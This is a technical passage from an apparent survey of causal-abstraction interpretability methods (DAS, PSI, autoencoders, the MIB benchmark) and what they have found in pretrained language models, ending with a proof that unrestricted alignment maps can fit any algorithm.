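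A gradient score shows that a connection affects the answer, but not which variable it carries. The score could shorten the list of sites for DAS, but each remaining site would still need an interchange intervention. Chang and colleagues suggest approximate effect signatures as one way to apply PLOT to larger models.

### Costs that still rise with the model

The same number of passes takes more computation in a larger model. Attribution patching takes three passes whether a model has 2 billion weights or 200 billion, but each pass takes roughly 100 times as much computation in the larger model if it uses all its weights for every token. Total computation also grows in proportion to the number of examples. DAS and HyperDAS need backward passes throughout training, because they compute gradients from the output back to the site.

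Backward passes also need memory to store the activations from the forward pass. For one 80-token prompt, Alpaca's residual stream alone contains about 10.5 million numbers across its layers. An 8,000-token prompt would produce about a billion. Methods that learn a mask over connections need more memory still. The one in *MIB* did not fit on an 80 GB GPU for the larger models, even with one example at a time.

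Longer prompts also add candidate sites. The number of sites in an exhaustive search grows in proportion to the number of tokens, but HyperDAS scores pairs of tokens, so the number of scores grows with the square of prompt length. Two 80-token prompts have 6,400 pairs, while two 8,000-token prompts have 64 million.

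## Where the hypothesis and the expected answers come from

HyperDAS and PLOT make it easier to find a variable, but a researcher still has to say which variable to look for. DAS, Boundless DAS, HyperDAS and PLOT all need an algorithm that a computer can run and a *counterfactual dataset*, a list of base and source inputs labelled with the algorithm's answer after each swap. The researcher therefore has to choose an explanation before studying the model.

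### How the pairs decide what a search can find

For two-digit addition, *MIB* uses the algorithm that children learn at school. It adds the units digits, stores a carry of 1 if they make ten or more, and adds the carry to the tens digits. The carry is 1 in 17 + 25 = 42 and 0 in 30 + 47 = 77. If we run 17 + 25 with the carry from 30 + 47, the tens digit becomes 1 + 2 + 0 = 3, and the algorithm outputs 32.

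A subspace might encode something other than the carry, such as the units digits or the finished answer. The table shows what the output would then be for three pairs.

| Taken from the source | Base 17 + 25, source 30 + 47 | Base 17 + 25, source 48 + 36 | Base 17 + 75, source 11 + 71 |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 42 | 42 | 92 |
| the carry | 32 | 42 | 82 |
| both units digits | 37 | 44 | 82 |
| both tens digits | 82 | 82 | 92 |
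| the whole answer | 77 | 84 | 82 |

With 30 + 47 as the source, every candidate predicts a different output, so the pair distinguishes them all. With 48 + 36, the carry is the same as in the base, so the pair tests whether the swap correctly leaves the answer unchanged. With 11 + 71, three of the candidates predict 82. A search trained only on pairs like this last one could score perfectly by finding the finished answer, which would show nothing about a carry.

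Half of the pairs for this task in *MIB* are of that last kind. Their tens digits and final units digit stay the same, so a swap is less likely to disturb anything else. The other half are random pairs, which rule out most of the alternatives. Two random sums have the same carry about half the time, so a swap that did nothing would be right on about half of the random pairs and none of the others, which gives a baseline of about 25% overall.

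At its best layer, DAS scored 35% on Gemma-2-2B and 65% on Llama-3.1-8B. *MIB* suggests that the models may have no carry variable, or may store it in a non-linear form.

### Behaviors for which nobody has an algorithm

Researchers could write the dataset for the carry because they know how to add. Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026), in *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, contrast this with a network trained to predict how proteins fold, for which people do not know what steps to propose. People also do not know what steps to propose for many behaviors of a general-purpose language model, such as choosing a tone for a reply or judging whether an argument is convincing. Researchers tend to return to tasks with a known algorithm, and Huang and colleagues used only high-level models that earlier work had proposed and verified.

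Even when people can write an algorithm for a task, the model may use a different one. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B answers "what month is six months after August?" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. The model represents the months in a circle, so a natural guess would have been that it moves around the circle.

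Searching for the answer month would not have revealed this. DAS found that variable just after layer 18 with an IIA of about 100%, but both algorithms predict this result. Feucht and colleagues told the algorithms apart by swapping activations between month questions and ordinary sums. When they moved the result of a month question into a sum, the model output the predicted total, or that total plus 100, in over 60% of cases. It also gave different numbers for totals of 9 and 21, although both stand for September. A dataset of only month questions would not have paired month questions with sums.

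A model may also use concepts that people have no name for, and then any algorithm a person would think of might not fit the model. The search then returns low scores, which give little guidance on what to try next, although Li and colleagues have a method for improving a hypothesis that fits only some inputs.

### Declaring the answers instead of the algorithm

Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, point out that IIA compares the network's output only with the algorithm's final output and ignores the algorithm's earlier steps. A researcher could therefore state the expected output directly, without writing an algorithm. In their method, PSI, the researcher writes a short *semantic program* with two parts.

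The *outcome library* lists the possible answers, one for each value of the variable. When the variable is the answer position in the multiple-choice task and a question's options are labeled X, C, P and A, the library is those four letters in that order. It does not indicate which one is correct.

The *transport rule* defines how a swap should change the answer. When the position is swapped, the base run should take on the source's position, whatever label is there.

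The expected answers then come from the model under study, with its weights frozen. For each prompt *x*, PSI takes the probability that the model gives to each answer $o_i$ in the library and rescales these probabilities to add up to 1:

$$q_i(x)=\frac{p(o_i\mid x)}{\sum_j p(o_j\mid x)}$$

If the model gives C a probability of 0.70 and the other three letters 0.05 each, this *reading* is (0.06, 0.82, 0.06, 0.06). If a source question with the labels K, B, Q and D has the reading (0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.80), the target for the base run after the swap is the same list, applied to the base's own labels, so A should get 80%. Training adjusts a subspace of fixed size until the swap produces readings close to the targets. The swap is the same as in DAS, but PSI pairs base and source prompts at random.

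Some variables matter only for some prompts, like the city attributes in *RAVEL*. The rule for these is

$$\tau=\gamma\,q(s)+(1-\gamma)\,q(b)$$

where $\tau$ is the target, $q(s)$ and $q(b)$ are the source and base readings, and $\gamma$ is 1 if the base prompt asks about the swapped attribute and 0 otherwise. The source prompt may not ask about the attribute at all, so Muratore and Mathis put a separate question to the model to measure its value.

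How much work this saves depends on the variable. For the carry in 47 + 28, the library contains 75 and 65, the sums with and without the carry. To write those entries, the researcher has to solve the problem and know what a carry does, which is most of the original algorithm.

### How it compares with DAS

Muratore and Mathis retrained DAS to find the position variable at layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, using the same number of updates and training examples as for PSI. DAS scored 91.7%, and PSI scored between 89.0% and 92.0%, depending on how training treated the probability of answers outside the library. The methods are effectively tied, because the test had only 122 pairs and each pair changes a score by 0.8 points.

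Although the two methods tied overall, the standard version of PSI may be weaker on the 37 test pairs where both the position and the labels differ. It scored 79% on these pairs, while DAS scored 86%. The gap is only two or three pairs, too few to tell whether PSI is really weaker, but these are the pairs that best separate the position from the letter.

Another experiment tested how much the curated pairs contribute. Shuffling which source went with which base lowered the score by less than 0.1 points when the targets came from the model, and by 1.3 points when they came from the algorithm. Drawing the sources from a less varied set of prompts lowered it by 5.6 points. On this task, varied source prompts mattered more than careful pairing. That is plausible for a variable with four common values, but it may not hold for one such as "W equals X", which is almost always false when the objects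 are random.

These comparisons used only training prompts that the model answered correctly, so they still depended on the correct answers. Without this filter, PSI scored about one point lower on Gemma-2-2B.

Muratore and Mathis also withheld the correct answers entirely for school science questions from the ARC dataset. No short algorithm answers such questions, and Gemma-2-2B got 80% of the training questions right. After training, they made swaps between unseen questions and checked whether the base run gave the answer the model had chosen for the source question.

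| Target used in training | All 589 pairs | 111 pairs whose source question the model got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| the model's probabilities (PSI) | 94.8% | 85.9% |
| the model's top answer | 92.9% | 79.3% |
| the correct answer | 92.4% | 72.1% |
| no swap | 25.6% | 30.6% |

The differences are largest on questions the model got wrong, where the correct answer doesn't match what the model computed, which is what a swap moves. However, the measure favors PSI, which trains on the model's own answers. When Muratore and Mathis scored the subspaces against correct answers on the pairs in *MIB*, training on correct answers scored slightly higher than PSI, 71.5% to 70.0%.

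The ARC test also has the same weakness as the 11 + 71 pair. School questions normally label their options A to D, so the position and the letter change together, and a subspace that carried only the final answer letter would pass. Some of the pairs in *MIB* change the labels, and the score of 70% there is too high for a subspace that carried only the letter.

PSI scores 1 to 7 points below the published DAS results on *RAVEL* at the best layer, for all three attributes in both models tested. This is probably because errors in the model's readings carry over into the targets. The library mixed countries, continents and languages, and the model's top choice for a city's continent was right on only 44% of prompts. PSI also did worse than DAS at isolating the repeated name in indirect object identification, but the targets for that task came from the causal model in *MIB*, so the result is little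 evidence of how PSI performs without a causal model.

A fixed library also lets a researcher request an answer without a source prompt. Muratore and Mathis trained the subspace together with a small controller that calculates what to change in it. On multiple-choice questions, the model gave the requested option 94.8% of the time. For the carry, it gave the requested sum 63.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

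### What a located variable leaves unexplained

If PSI succeeds on a multiple-choice task, we know where the model holds the position of the option it will choose, but not how it matched the question to that option. DAS doesn't explain the matching here either, because the algorithm in *MIB* gets the position from a lookup table and specifies only the step from position to letter.

The loss is greater for algorithms with several interacting variables. An algorithm for hierarchical equality computes its output by comparing P with Q, so it predicts the output when the values of P and Q are swapped in from different sources. A semantic program for P alone doesn't predict that output, so this test can't refute it.

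The price task from the Alpaca study shows another limit. The answer "no" can mean that the price is too low or too high, so the result of the lower-bound comparison can't be read from the model's answer. The researcher would need a separate question to measure it, and would also have to specify in the transport rule that the comparison decides the answer only when the base price is below the upper bound. By then, the researcher has written most of *Left and Right Boundary*. PSI saves the most work when the value of the variable is visible in the answer.

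### Decomposing the activations first

Other methods put off the hypothesis until after the search. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that learns to rebuild an activation vector from a few items in a large dictionary of directions:

$$h\approx b+\sum_i f_i(h)\,d_i$$

Each $d_i$ is a direction, $b$ is a constant vector, and $f_i(h)$ is the strength of feature *i*, which is zero for most features on any given input. Training needs only activations from ordinary text. A *transcoder* uses the same idea to predict the output of a feed-forward block from its input through a few active features. An *attribution graph* then traces, for one prompt, how the active features influence each other and the output. The researcher tries to name a feature by looking at the texts on which it is active.

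Before searching with DAS, the researcher has to understand the task, write the algorithm and design pairs that separate its variables, but any variable found already has a name and a prediction to test. Preparing a sparse autoencoder takes computation and little knowledge of any task, but may produce tens of thousands of unnamed features. A name based on examples is a hypothesis that needs to be tested with an intervention. Finding out which features make up the carry also requires the algorithm. *MIB* used the algorithm and the counterfactual dataset to select features from public autoencoders, and still got lower scores than with DAS on most variables.

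Saulus and colleagues try to learn the high-level model itself. Suppose three neurons all influence the same three later neurons. A single factor placed between the groups replaces nine connections with six and summarizes everything the first group does to the second. They prove that factors of this kind form a causal abstraction of the system. To make the factors essentially unique, they assume that each factor has some neurons that affect only it and some that only it affects. They tested the theory on simulated systems with a known answer. For a network that does arithmetic, they could only judge whether the learned factors made sense, so a person still had to interpret the result.

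*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) translates a transformer's weights into a program in RASP, a language whose operations mirror those of a transformer. Under a simplifying assumption about normalization, the program behaves exactly like the network, but its length grows exponentially with the number of layers. Searching for a smaller program that is still sufficient often yields one short enough to read.

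### Language models that propose the hypothesis

Language models can now do some of the interpreting. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes a shift toward systems that propose, test and revise hypotheses in a cycle.

Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, had Claude Sonnet 4 write a Python program for each of the 1,664 attention heads in four models, at a total cost of about $150. Each program predicts from the text alone which tokens a head will attend to. Replacing a quarter of the heads with programs raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by as little as 16%. But in one model, TinyLlama, deleting the same heads did no more harm than replacing them until about a quarter were gone, so the programs there may have replaced heads that hardly mattered. The programs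 also replace only the calculation of which tokens a head attends to, while the model's own weights still determine what information the head passes on.

Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 six circuits that researchers had already explained, and asked it to work out what each component does. Its explanations looked competitive with the experts', but the model had apparently memorized at least one of the published analyses and could guess others from superficial cues. A version that received a fixed set of results and ran no experiments did about as well. The published explanations were not always reliable either. One attention head that researchers had labelled a "previous-token head" gave the previous token the most attention in only 42% of 150 texts.

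*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) used 84 small transformers trained to implement known programs, to avoid memorized answers. The agent observes a component, proposes a role for it, and tests the proposal with interventions. If the test fails, it tries another role. The best of four language models chose the right role from five categories for 79% of components, compared with 44% for always choosing the most common one. Its written descriptions were less accurate, and no model's descriptions averaged above 0.59 out of 1.

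The stronger models usually based their first hypotheses on what they had observed. More failures came later, from incomplete tests, code that did not run, or hypotheses the agent never resolved. GPT-5.4 designed the soundest tests, but only 52% of its attempts to run code succeeded. An agent using Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly explained 8 of 10 components in a Llama-3-8B circuit that adds three numbers. Other researchers had already published an analysis of that circuit, though, so the agent may have relied partly on memory.

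Both agents started from a circuit that someone had already located, and they described its components one at a time. DAS instead needs a hypothesis in the form of an algorithm whose variables may be spread across many components. It also needs input pairs that separate those variables.

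## What has been found in pretrained language models

Researchers have tested causal models on pretrained language models with 117 million to 405 billion weights. How well a causal model fits depends heavily on the variable.

### The MIB benchmark

Scores are hard to compare when every study chooses its own model, task and input pairs, so *MIB* provides a standard set of all three. Half of the benchmark ranks methods for finding circuits, including the gradient shortcuts described earlier. The other half ranks methods for finding variables. Each of these methods must identify a site and the part of its activations that carries the variable, and for most tasks the score is the IIA on a fixed set of prompt pairs. Anyone can submit a method, and the final score is computed on a private test set.

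The baseline tests used GPT-2 Small (117 million weights), Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion), Gemma-2 (2 billion) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion). The variables come from five tasks: multiple-choice questions about colors (MCQA), the easier school science questions from ARC, two-digit addition, questions about cities from *RAVEL*, and indirect object identification (IOI). A pair of prompts counts only if the model answers both correctly, so the scores don't cover the models' mistakes.

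The benchmark compares DAS with four simpler methods. Three of them split the activations into predefined units (neurons, principal components or sparse autoencoder features) and learn only which units to swap. The fourth swaps the whole vector. The table gives IIA in percent at the best layer.

| Variable | Model | DAS | Neurons | Principal components | Autoencoder features | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
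| Answer position (ARC) | Gemma-2 | 88 | 80 | 81 | 70 | 74 |
| Answer position (ARC) | Llama-3.1 | 84 | 82 | 83 | 67 | 72 |
| A city's continent | Gemma-2 | 85 | 71 | 70 | 72 | 62 |
| A city's continent | Llama-3.1 | 83 | 80 | 74 | 72 | 62 |
| A city's country | Gemma-2 | 67 | 65 | 53 | 56 | 57 |
| A city's country | Llama-3.1 | 64 | 59 | 54 | 57 | 53 |
| Carry | Gemma-2 | 35 | 43 | 44 | 44 | 35 |
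| Carry | Llama-3.1 | 65 | 58 | 56 | 55 | 45 |

DAS did best overall, though not on the carry in Gemma-2. It has an advantage because it is the only one of these methods that learns its directions from the causal model. Sparse autoencoder features did no better than plain neurons, and did 10 to 15 points worse on the answer position. This is disappointing for anyone who hoped that autoencoder features would already match causal variables. But the comparison only tests for variables that a researcher has already named, and autoencoders may still be useful for finding variables that nobody has thought of.

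The percentages also have different baselines. A swap that did nothing would score about 50% for a city's country, so the 64% and 67% that DAS scored there are modest. The same swap would score only about 25% for the carry, but Llama's 65% is still weak evidence, because a swap that moved the finished answer would be right on about half of the pairs. The result for the answer position is more convincing. A swap with no effect would be right on the pairs that change only the letters of the options, but those are probably only about a third of the total.

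Gemma-2's tokenizer splits numbers into single digits, while Llama-3.1's keeps a two-digit number as one token. The benchmark's designers think this probably explains why the two models score so differently on the carry.

### Two signals in indirect object identification

Indirect object identification (IOI) is one of the most studied tasks in mechanistic interpretability, partly because even small models do it well. To complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", a model has to avoid the repeated name, John. In 2023, Wang, Variengien and colleagues found four attention heads in GPT-2 Small that make the repeated name a less likely answer. The heads seemed to carry two signals, one for which name to avoid and one for where that name first appeared, which in this example is second, after Mary.

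*MIB* treats these signals as two variables. Suppose the source sentence begins "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave". The name to avoid is still John, but it now comes first. Moving only the position signal into the original run makes one signal point to John and the other to Mary. The causal model predicts how much this changes the network's preference for Mary over John.

The prediction is a number, so the score is the mean squared error, and lower is better. DAS scored 2.20 for the position and 2.08 for the name. The best division into whole heads, with one head for the name and three for the position, scored 2.45 and 2.82. The signals are therefore largely separate at the level of heads, and subspaces separate them a little better. The fit is still loose, since an error of 2.1 means that the predicted odds between the two names are typically wrong by a factor of about four.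 The test covers only GPT-2 Small, because it started from heads that earlier work had located in that model.

### What the 2025 shared task improved

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition based on the benchmark. Only one team entered the contest for finding variables, submitting two versions of DAS that pass the features through a non-linear function during training. The simpler version uses a fixed curve, and the other adds a small neural network.

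On Llama-3.1, the simpler version raised the best score for a city's country from 64% to 79%, for its language from 70% to 79%, and for its continent from 83% to 89%. On the carry, it scored 65%, the same as ordinary DAS. The version with the extra network did about as well on the city attributes and raised the score for the answer position in MCQA from 91% to 94%.

The simpler version gained as much on the cities, so the extra network probably wasn't the reason for the improvement. Some of it may have come from better tuning, since the original baselines were not exhaustively tuned. Arad and colleagues want further checks that the learned features belong to the model and were not created by the search for them.

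Three teams entered the circuit contest. Averaging the scores of several methods and discarding connections whose estimated effect was positive on some samples and negative on others worked best. Scores on the benchmark's measure of how far circuits differ from the full model had little room to improve. The best result for IOI in Qwen-2.5 stayed at 0.01, and the best for MCQA went from 0.05 to 0.04. The method that discards unstable connections did well on most tasks but scored 0.45 on MCQA in Llama-3.1, worse than the 0.09 previously achieved with a single gradient.

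### How Llama adds months

The low scores for the carry may mean the models add in some other way. Feucht and colleagues, who showed that Llama-3.1-8B turns "six months after August" into 6 + 8, also studied how the model computes the total.

They used DAS to look for three variables at the last token: the starting month, the number of months to add, and the resulting month. Just before the feed-forward block of layer 18, they could swap either input with an IIA above 95%. Just after the block, IIA for the starting month was about 80 points lower, and the resulting month had appeared. Weekdays, hours and ordinary sums gave much the same pattern, although they ran a separate search for each.

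Within the block, the model's accuracy on ordinary sums depends mostly on 28 neurons, 0.2% of the total. Deleting them cut accuracy from 95% to 24%, while deleting all the other neurons in the block left it at 86%.

These neurons represent the total as a set of angles. For a period $T$, the number $n$ has the angle

$$\theta_T(n)=360^\circ\times\frac{n}{T}$$

and the model uses periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Take 17 + 25. With a period of 10, the angles are 252° and 180°. They add up to 432°, which is the same direction as 72°, the angle of 2, so this period gives the last digit of 42. With a period of 100, the angles are 61.2° and 90°, and their sum, 151.2°, is the angle of 42 itself. The long period gives the rough size of the number, and the short ones make it precise. When Feucht and colleagues deleted just the two neurons for odd and even totals, the model became more likely to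 give a neighboring answer.

No step in this calculation produces a carried 1. If Llama also adds larger numbers this way, a search for the carry would find little, which could explain the low score in *MIB*. Both results come from the same model, but the study did not test for a carry.

The model apparently does not use its circle of months to do the addition. The circle is present at the token for the starting month, but at the last token, a circle for the answer appears only at layers 22 to 25, several layers after the model has computed the total.

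The experiments also help explain why Llama often gets questions such as "twenty months after October" wrong. When Feucht and colleagues moved the result from these failed questions into an ordinary sum, the model output the correct total (30 in this example) in 63% of cases. In those cases, it had added correctly but failed to convert the total into a month. How the conversion works is still unknown, and the researchers don't assume that other models add the same way.

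In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1-8B*, Chowdhury, Liu and colleagues (2026) found another use of addition in this model. They gave it sequences of non-repeating numbers whose differences follow a repeating pattern. By swapping activations, they found evidence that the model looks up the difference that came next when the pattern first appeared and adds it to the last number. They ran the swaps on only 100 sequences that the model had continued perfectly, which it did not do reliably. Its average error was 4.3, compared with about 5 if it had just repeated the last number.

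### Three ways to choose a pronoun

A model may also follow several rules at once. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) studies prompts that introduce a technician with the pronoun "they", mention a customer as "she", and then leave a blank for the technician's pronoun. A model that links each person to their pronoun will write "they", one that repeats the latest pronoun will write "she", and one that relies on a stereotype about technicians will write "he".

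The researchers treated each rule as a separate causal model and searched for it with Boundless DAS at every second layer of six models. The table gives the best IIA.

| Model | Linked pronoun | Latest pronoun | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| OLMo-2 13B | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
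| Gemma-2 9B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

Every rule had some support in every model, and none was consistently the strongest. But two rules often predict the same pronoun, so a subspace can score well for the wrong rule. To check, Trinley and colleagues tested the rotation learned for each rule on pairs designed to isolate the others. The rule of repeating the latest pronoun was clearly distinct. In Gemma-2, its rotation scored 0.99 on its own pairs and 0.00 on the stereotype pairs. The rotations for the linked pronoun and the stereotype tended to succeed and fail on the same pairs. Both may correspond to a single subspace that connects an occupation with a pronoun, whatever the source of the connection.

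The paper's main result is that the three rules together account for 91–99.5% of model behavior. This score measures how similar the predicted probabilities of the three pronouns are to the model's own, not the share of correct predictions, and it is lenient. If a model gives "he" 60% and the other two pronouns 20% each, a prediction that gives "she" 60% and the other two 20% each still scores about 85%. In OLMo-2 32B, the linked pronoun alone scored 98.0%, compared with 99.1% for all three rules. The 91–99.5% result is therefore weak evidence that a model needs all three.

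Removing attention heads gave stronger evidence that the rules compete. In Qwen2.5 7B, removing one head that helped copy the latest pronoun raised accuracy from 46% to 90% on 50 test prompts, while removing a random head lowered it by 5 points. The model evidently had the information it needed to answer correctly, but the copied pronoun usually overrode it.

### Keeping track of what characters believe

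*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) studies the largest models in this research. It uses short stories in which two people each fill a container without seeing what the other does. For example, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model has to say what one of them believes a container holds, or answer "unknown" if that person could not know.

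The hypothesis is that the model uses two lookups, which the researchers call *lookbacks*. The model first marks each person, container and drink as the first or second of its kind. Next to each drink's mark, it stores the marks of the matching person and container. For a question about Carla and the cup, both second, the model looks back for the drink stored with those marks and retrieves that drink's own mark, "second". It then looks back again for the word with that mark and answers "coffee".

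One swap tests both lookups. The base story is the one above, with the answer "coffee". The source story reverses the order of the people and uses new drinks, so Carla comes first and the answer is "tea". If the last token holds only the mark "first", moving its vector into the base run should produce "beer", the first drink in the base story. In Llama-3-70B, the swap produced "beer" at layers 34 to 52. From layer 56, it produced "tea" in all 80 test cases, because the model had already retrieved the word.

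"Beer" is a telling result because it isn't the correct answer to either question. Similar experiments located the other steps.

| Information | Where it is | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| Marks of the people and containers | their own tokens in the story | 20–34 |
| The same marks, stored with the drink's mark | the drink's token | 33–38 |
| Mark of the correct drink | last token | 34–52 |
| The drink itself | last token | 56 onward |

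The mark of the correct drink plays the same role as the answer position in *MIB*. In both tasks, the model finds where the answer is before it finds what the answer is. Models seem to use such marks in more than one kind of task, which may explain why answer position fits well.

If the story adds that Bob can see Carla, the model has to update what Bob believes. Prakash and colleagues found signs of a third lookup in this case, but could not determine what it retrieves. Stories with three people were harder, and none of the three models in the study could consistently answer the questions about who sees whom.

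### The largest models analyzed

Prakash and colleagues repeated the belief experiments on Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-405B and found the same steps. Llama-3.1-405B, with 405 billion weights, seems to be the largest model on which anyone has tested a causal model in this way. But they swapped only whole vectors in these two models. In Llama-3-70B, they also learned which directions within a vector to swap, but they selected them from a fixed set instead of using DAS. OLMo-2 13B, used in the pronoun experiments, is the largest model with a learned rotation in the studies described here.

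Researchers were already studying large models in 2023, when Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind examined a circuit for multiple-choice questions in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights. Chinchilla has long since been overtaken, and the strongest models in late 2026 come from companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. These companies publish neither the models' weights nor the number of weights, so we can't compare sizes exactly. These models also commonly write out long reasoning before they answer, whereas the studies here examine how a model produces a short answer directly. Trinley and colleagues left out reasoning models, which make different mistakes with pronouns and may work differently inside.

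Limited computing power is one reason why most studies use small models. The weights of Llama-3-70B take up about 140 GB at 16 bits each, which just fits on the two 80 GB GPUs that Prakash and colleagues used. Llama-3.1-405B needs about 405 GB even at 8 bits, which requires at least six such GPUs. Prakash and colleagues ran it through NDIF, a publicly funded service that lets researchers intervene on models it hosts, but they still lacked the computing power to search for subspaces. The search in the smaller model chose among at most 500 directions, so the obstacle was probably the computation needed for the backward passes rather than the number of parameters to learn. Trinley and colleagues found a full search with Boundless DAS infeasible for models with 32 to 72 billion weights, so they swapped whole vectors on 200 examples instead.

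Access to the weights is a separate problem. An interchange intervention has to read and overwrite activations, and the public interfaces of closed models don't allow this. Outside researchers therefore can't run DAS on such a model, however much computing power they have, although the company's own staff could. DeepMind never released Chinchilla's weights either, so only researchers with internal access could have done the 2023 study. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports that modest hardware restricted its experiments to models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights and to 30 trials per pair of models in its main transfer test. It separately reports that its researchers had no access to the internals of leading commercial models.

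Computing power is the main limit on studying the largest open models. In 2025, Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters. It uses only about 32 billion of them for any one token, whereas the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and OLMo models described here use all of theirs. Kimi K2 still has a residual stream, so the same interventions are possible, but findings from the other models may not carry over.

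### Do simple algorithms fit larger models better?

A larger model may follow a rule more consistently, which would make its variables easier to find. But it also has the capacity to learn several methods of solving the same problem, and if it does, no single algorithm would describe it well.

The scores in *MIB* do not show how model size affects IIA. For the answer position in MCQA, the best IIA was 100% in Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion weights), 93% in Gemma-2 (2 billion) and 91% in Llama-3.1 (8 billion). These differences may not be due to size, because the test set has only 50 questions and the models differ in many other ways. For the carry in addition, the best IIA was higher in Llama-3.1 (65%) than in Gemma-2 (35%), but the way the models split numbers into tokens is a likelier cause than size.

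Comparisons within one model family are fairer. In the pronoun study, the score for the linked pronoun rose from 0.78 to 0.94 and then fell to 0.62 across the three OLMo-2 models, while the score for the stereotype kept rising. Makou and colleagues found that the subspace for a copying task was smaller in larger Pythia models. This suggests a tidier representation, but the task was very simple.

In *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026) tested a related effect of model size. They expected smaller models to share more between languages because these models have less capacity. They used DAS to find a single direction for a grammatical feature, such as singular or plural, in one language, then swapped activations along that direction in other languages. The directions carried over, especially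 between languages with similar grammar, but model size had no significant effect of its own. The four models ranged only from about 1 to 3.4 billion weights, so an effect could still appear over a wider range.

The belief study by Prakash and colleagues covers the widest range of model sizes, from 14 to 405 billion weights. They found the same algorithm in all three models they studied, but they chose those models because they could do the task. Of the 15 models they tried, only these three got more than 80% right both with and without statements about who sees whom. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct got 72% without such statements and 31% with them. Size alone did not determine accuracy, since Gemma-3 27B did worse than the 14-billion-weight Qwen model. Larger models make it possible to study harder tasks, but comparing only models that succeed cannot show whether the algorithm fits better as models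 grow.

The evidence therefore does not show whether larger models fit simple algorithms better or worse. To find out, researchers would need models of many sizes with the same training data and tokenizer, and a task that all of them do well. They would also have to search each model equally thoroughly, which is hardest for the largest ones.

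## Why a flexible enough search can fit any algorithm

Nearly all the scores for pretrained models come from swaps in rotated coordinates. A rotation is one of the simplest *alignment maps*, the functions that convert activations to new coordinates before a swap. The theory of causal abstraction permits any invertible map, but *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves that if researchers can use all of them, any algorithm for a task fits almost any network that solves it. A perfect IIA then does not show which algorithm the network uses.

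### The conditions and the proof

The two most important conditions apply to every layer of the network. First, distinct inputs must produce distinct activations, so that no layer loses information about the input. Transformers almost surely meet this condition before training, if we ignore rounding. Second, every answer must be reachable, which means that some setting of the layer's activations makes the rest of the network give that answer without a tie. Language models with large vocabularies could break this condition in theory, but they rarely seem to in practice.

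The other conditions are mild. The inputs must be countable, as text and digital images are. The network must solve the task and have enough layers and units to give each variable its own place, with a unit to spare in every layer.

For an algorithm with one variable, the proof builds the map as follows.

1. Choose a layer, and list the activations that ordinary inputs produce there.
2. Re-describe each of these activations in new coordinates, every one of which identifies the input by itself. There are more real numbers than inputs, so there are always enough codes. Assign the variable to one coordinate. Since that coordinate identifies the input, it also determines the variable's value.
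3. Swap that coordinate between two runs. The result is a mixed code, in which one coordinate identifies the source and the others identify the base. No ordinary run produces a mixed code, so the map can turn it back into any activation that is still free.
4. Work out what the algorithm answers after the swap, and choose an activation from which the network gives that answer. There are infinitely many of these, enough for every mixed code to have its own.

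When there are several variables, the proof repeats the construction layer by layer. In the last step, whoever builds the map runs the algorithm and stores its answers in the map, so the network only has to be able to produce each answer.

### A map that does the computation itself

A small network shows how little the network contributes. It receives two inputs, *a* and *b*, each 0 or 1, and should answer yes if both are 1. Its hidden layer is

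$$h_1=\max(0,\,a+b-1),\qquad h_2=a+2b,$$

and it answers yes if $h_1$ is above 0.5. The second unit has no effect on the answer. By this layer, the network has already combined the inputs.

Two algorithms would combine *a* and *b* later. Algorithm A stores *a* and answers yes if both *a* and *b* are 1. Algorithm B stores whether *a* equals *b* and answers yes if they are equal and *a* is 1. Both solve the task, but neither describes what the network does after the hidden layer.

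We number the inputs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) from 1 to 4, and the map sends the activation of input *k* to the code (*k*, *k*). Swapping the first coordinate from source *i* into base *j* gives the code (*i*, *j*). We turn this code into an activation with $h_1=1$ if the algorithm predicts yes and $h_1=0$ if it predicts no. We set $h_2$ to 10*i* + *j*, which keeps all the activations distinct.

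| Base | Source | Code after the swap | Activation chosen for A | Activation chosen for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (3, 2) | (1, 32), yes | (0, 32), no |
| (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 3) | (0, 13), no | (1, 13), yes |
| (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (1, 4) | (0, 14), no | (1, 14), yes |
| (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (3, 4) | (1, 34), yes | (0, 34), no |

There are 16 pairs of base and source inputs. Four pair an input with itself, so the swap changes nothing. We can choose the results of the other 12 swaps to match either algorithm, so either can have an IIA of 1.

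The network can score well on IIA without solving the task. If $h_1$ is 1 for every input, the network always answers yes and is right on one question in four. The 12 mixed codes still lead to the predicted answers, as does one of the four unchanged pairs, so IIA is 13/16, or 0.81.

### What trained maps can fit

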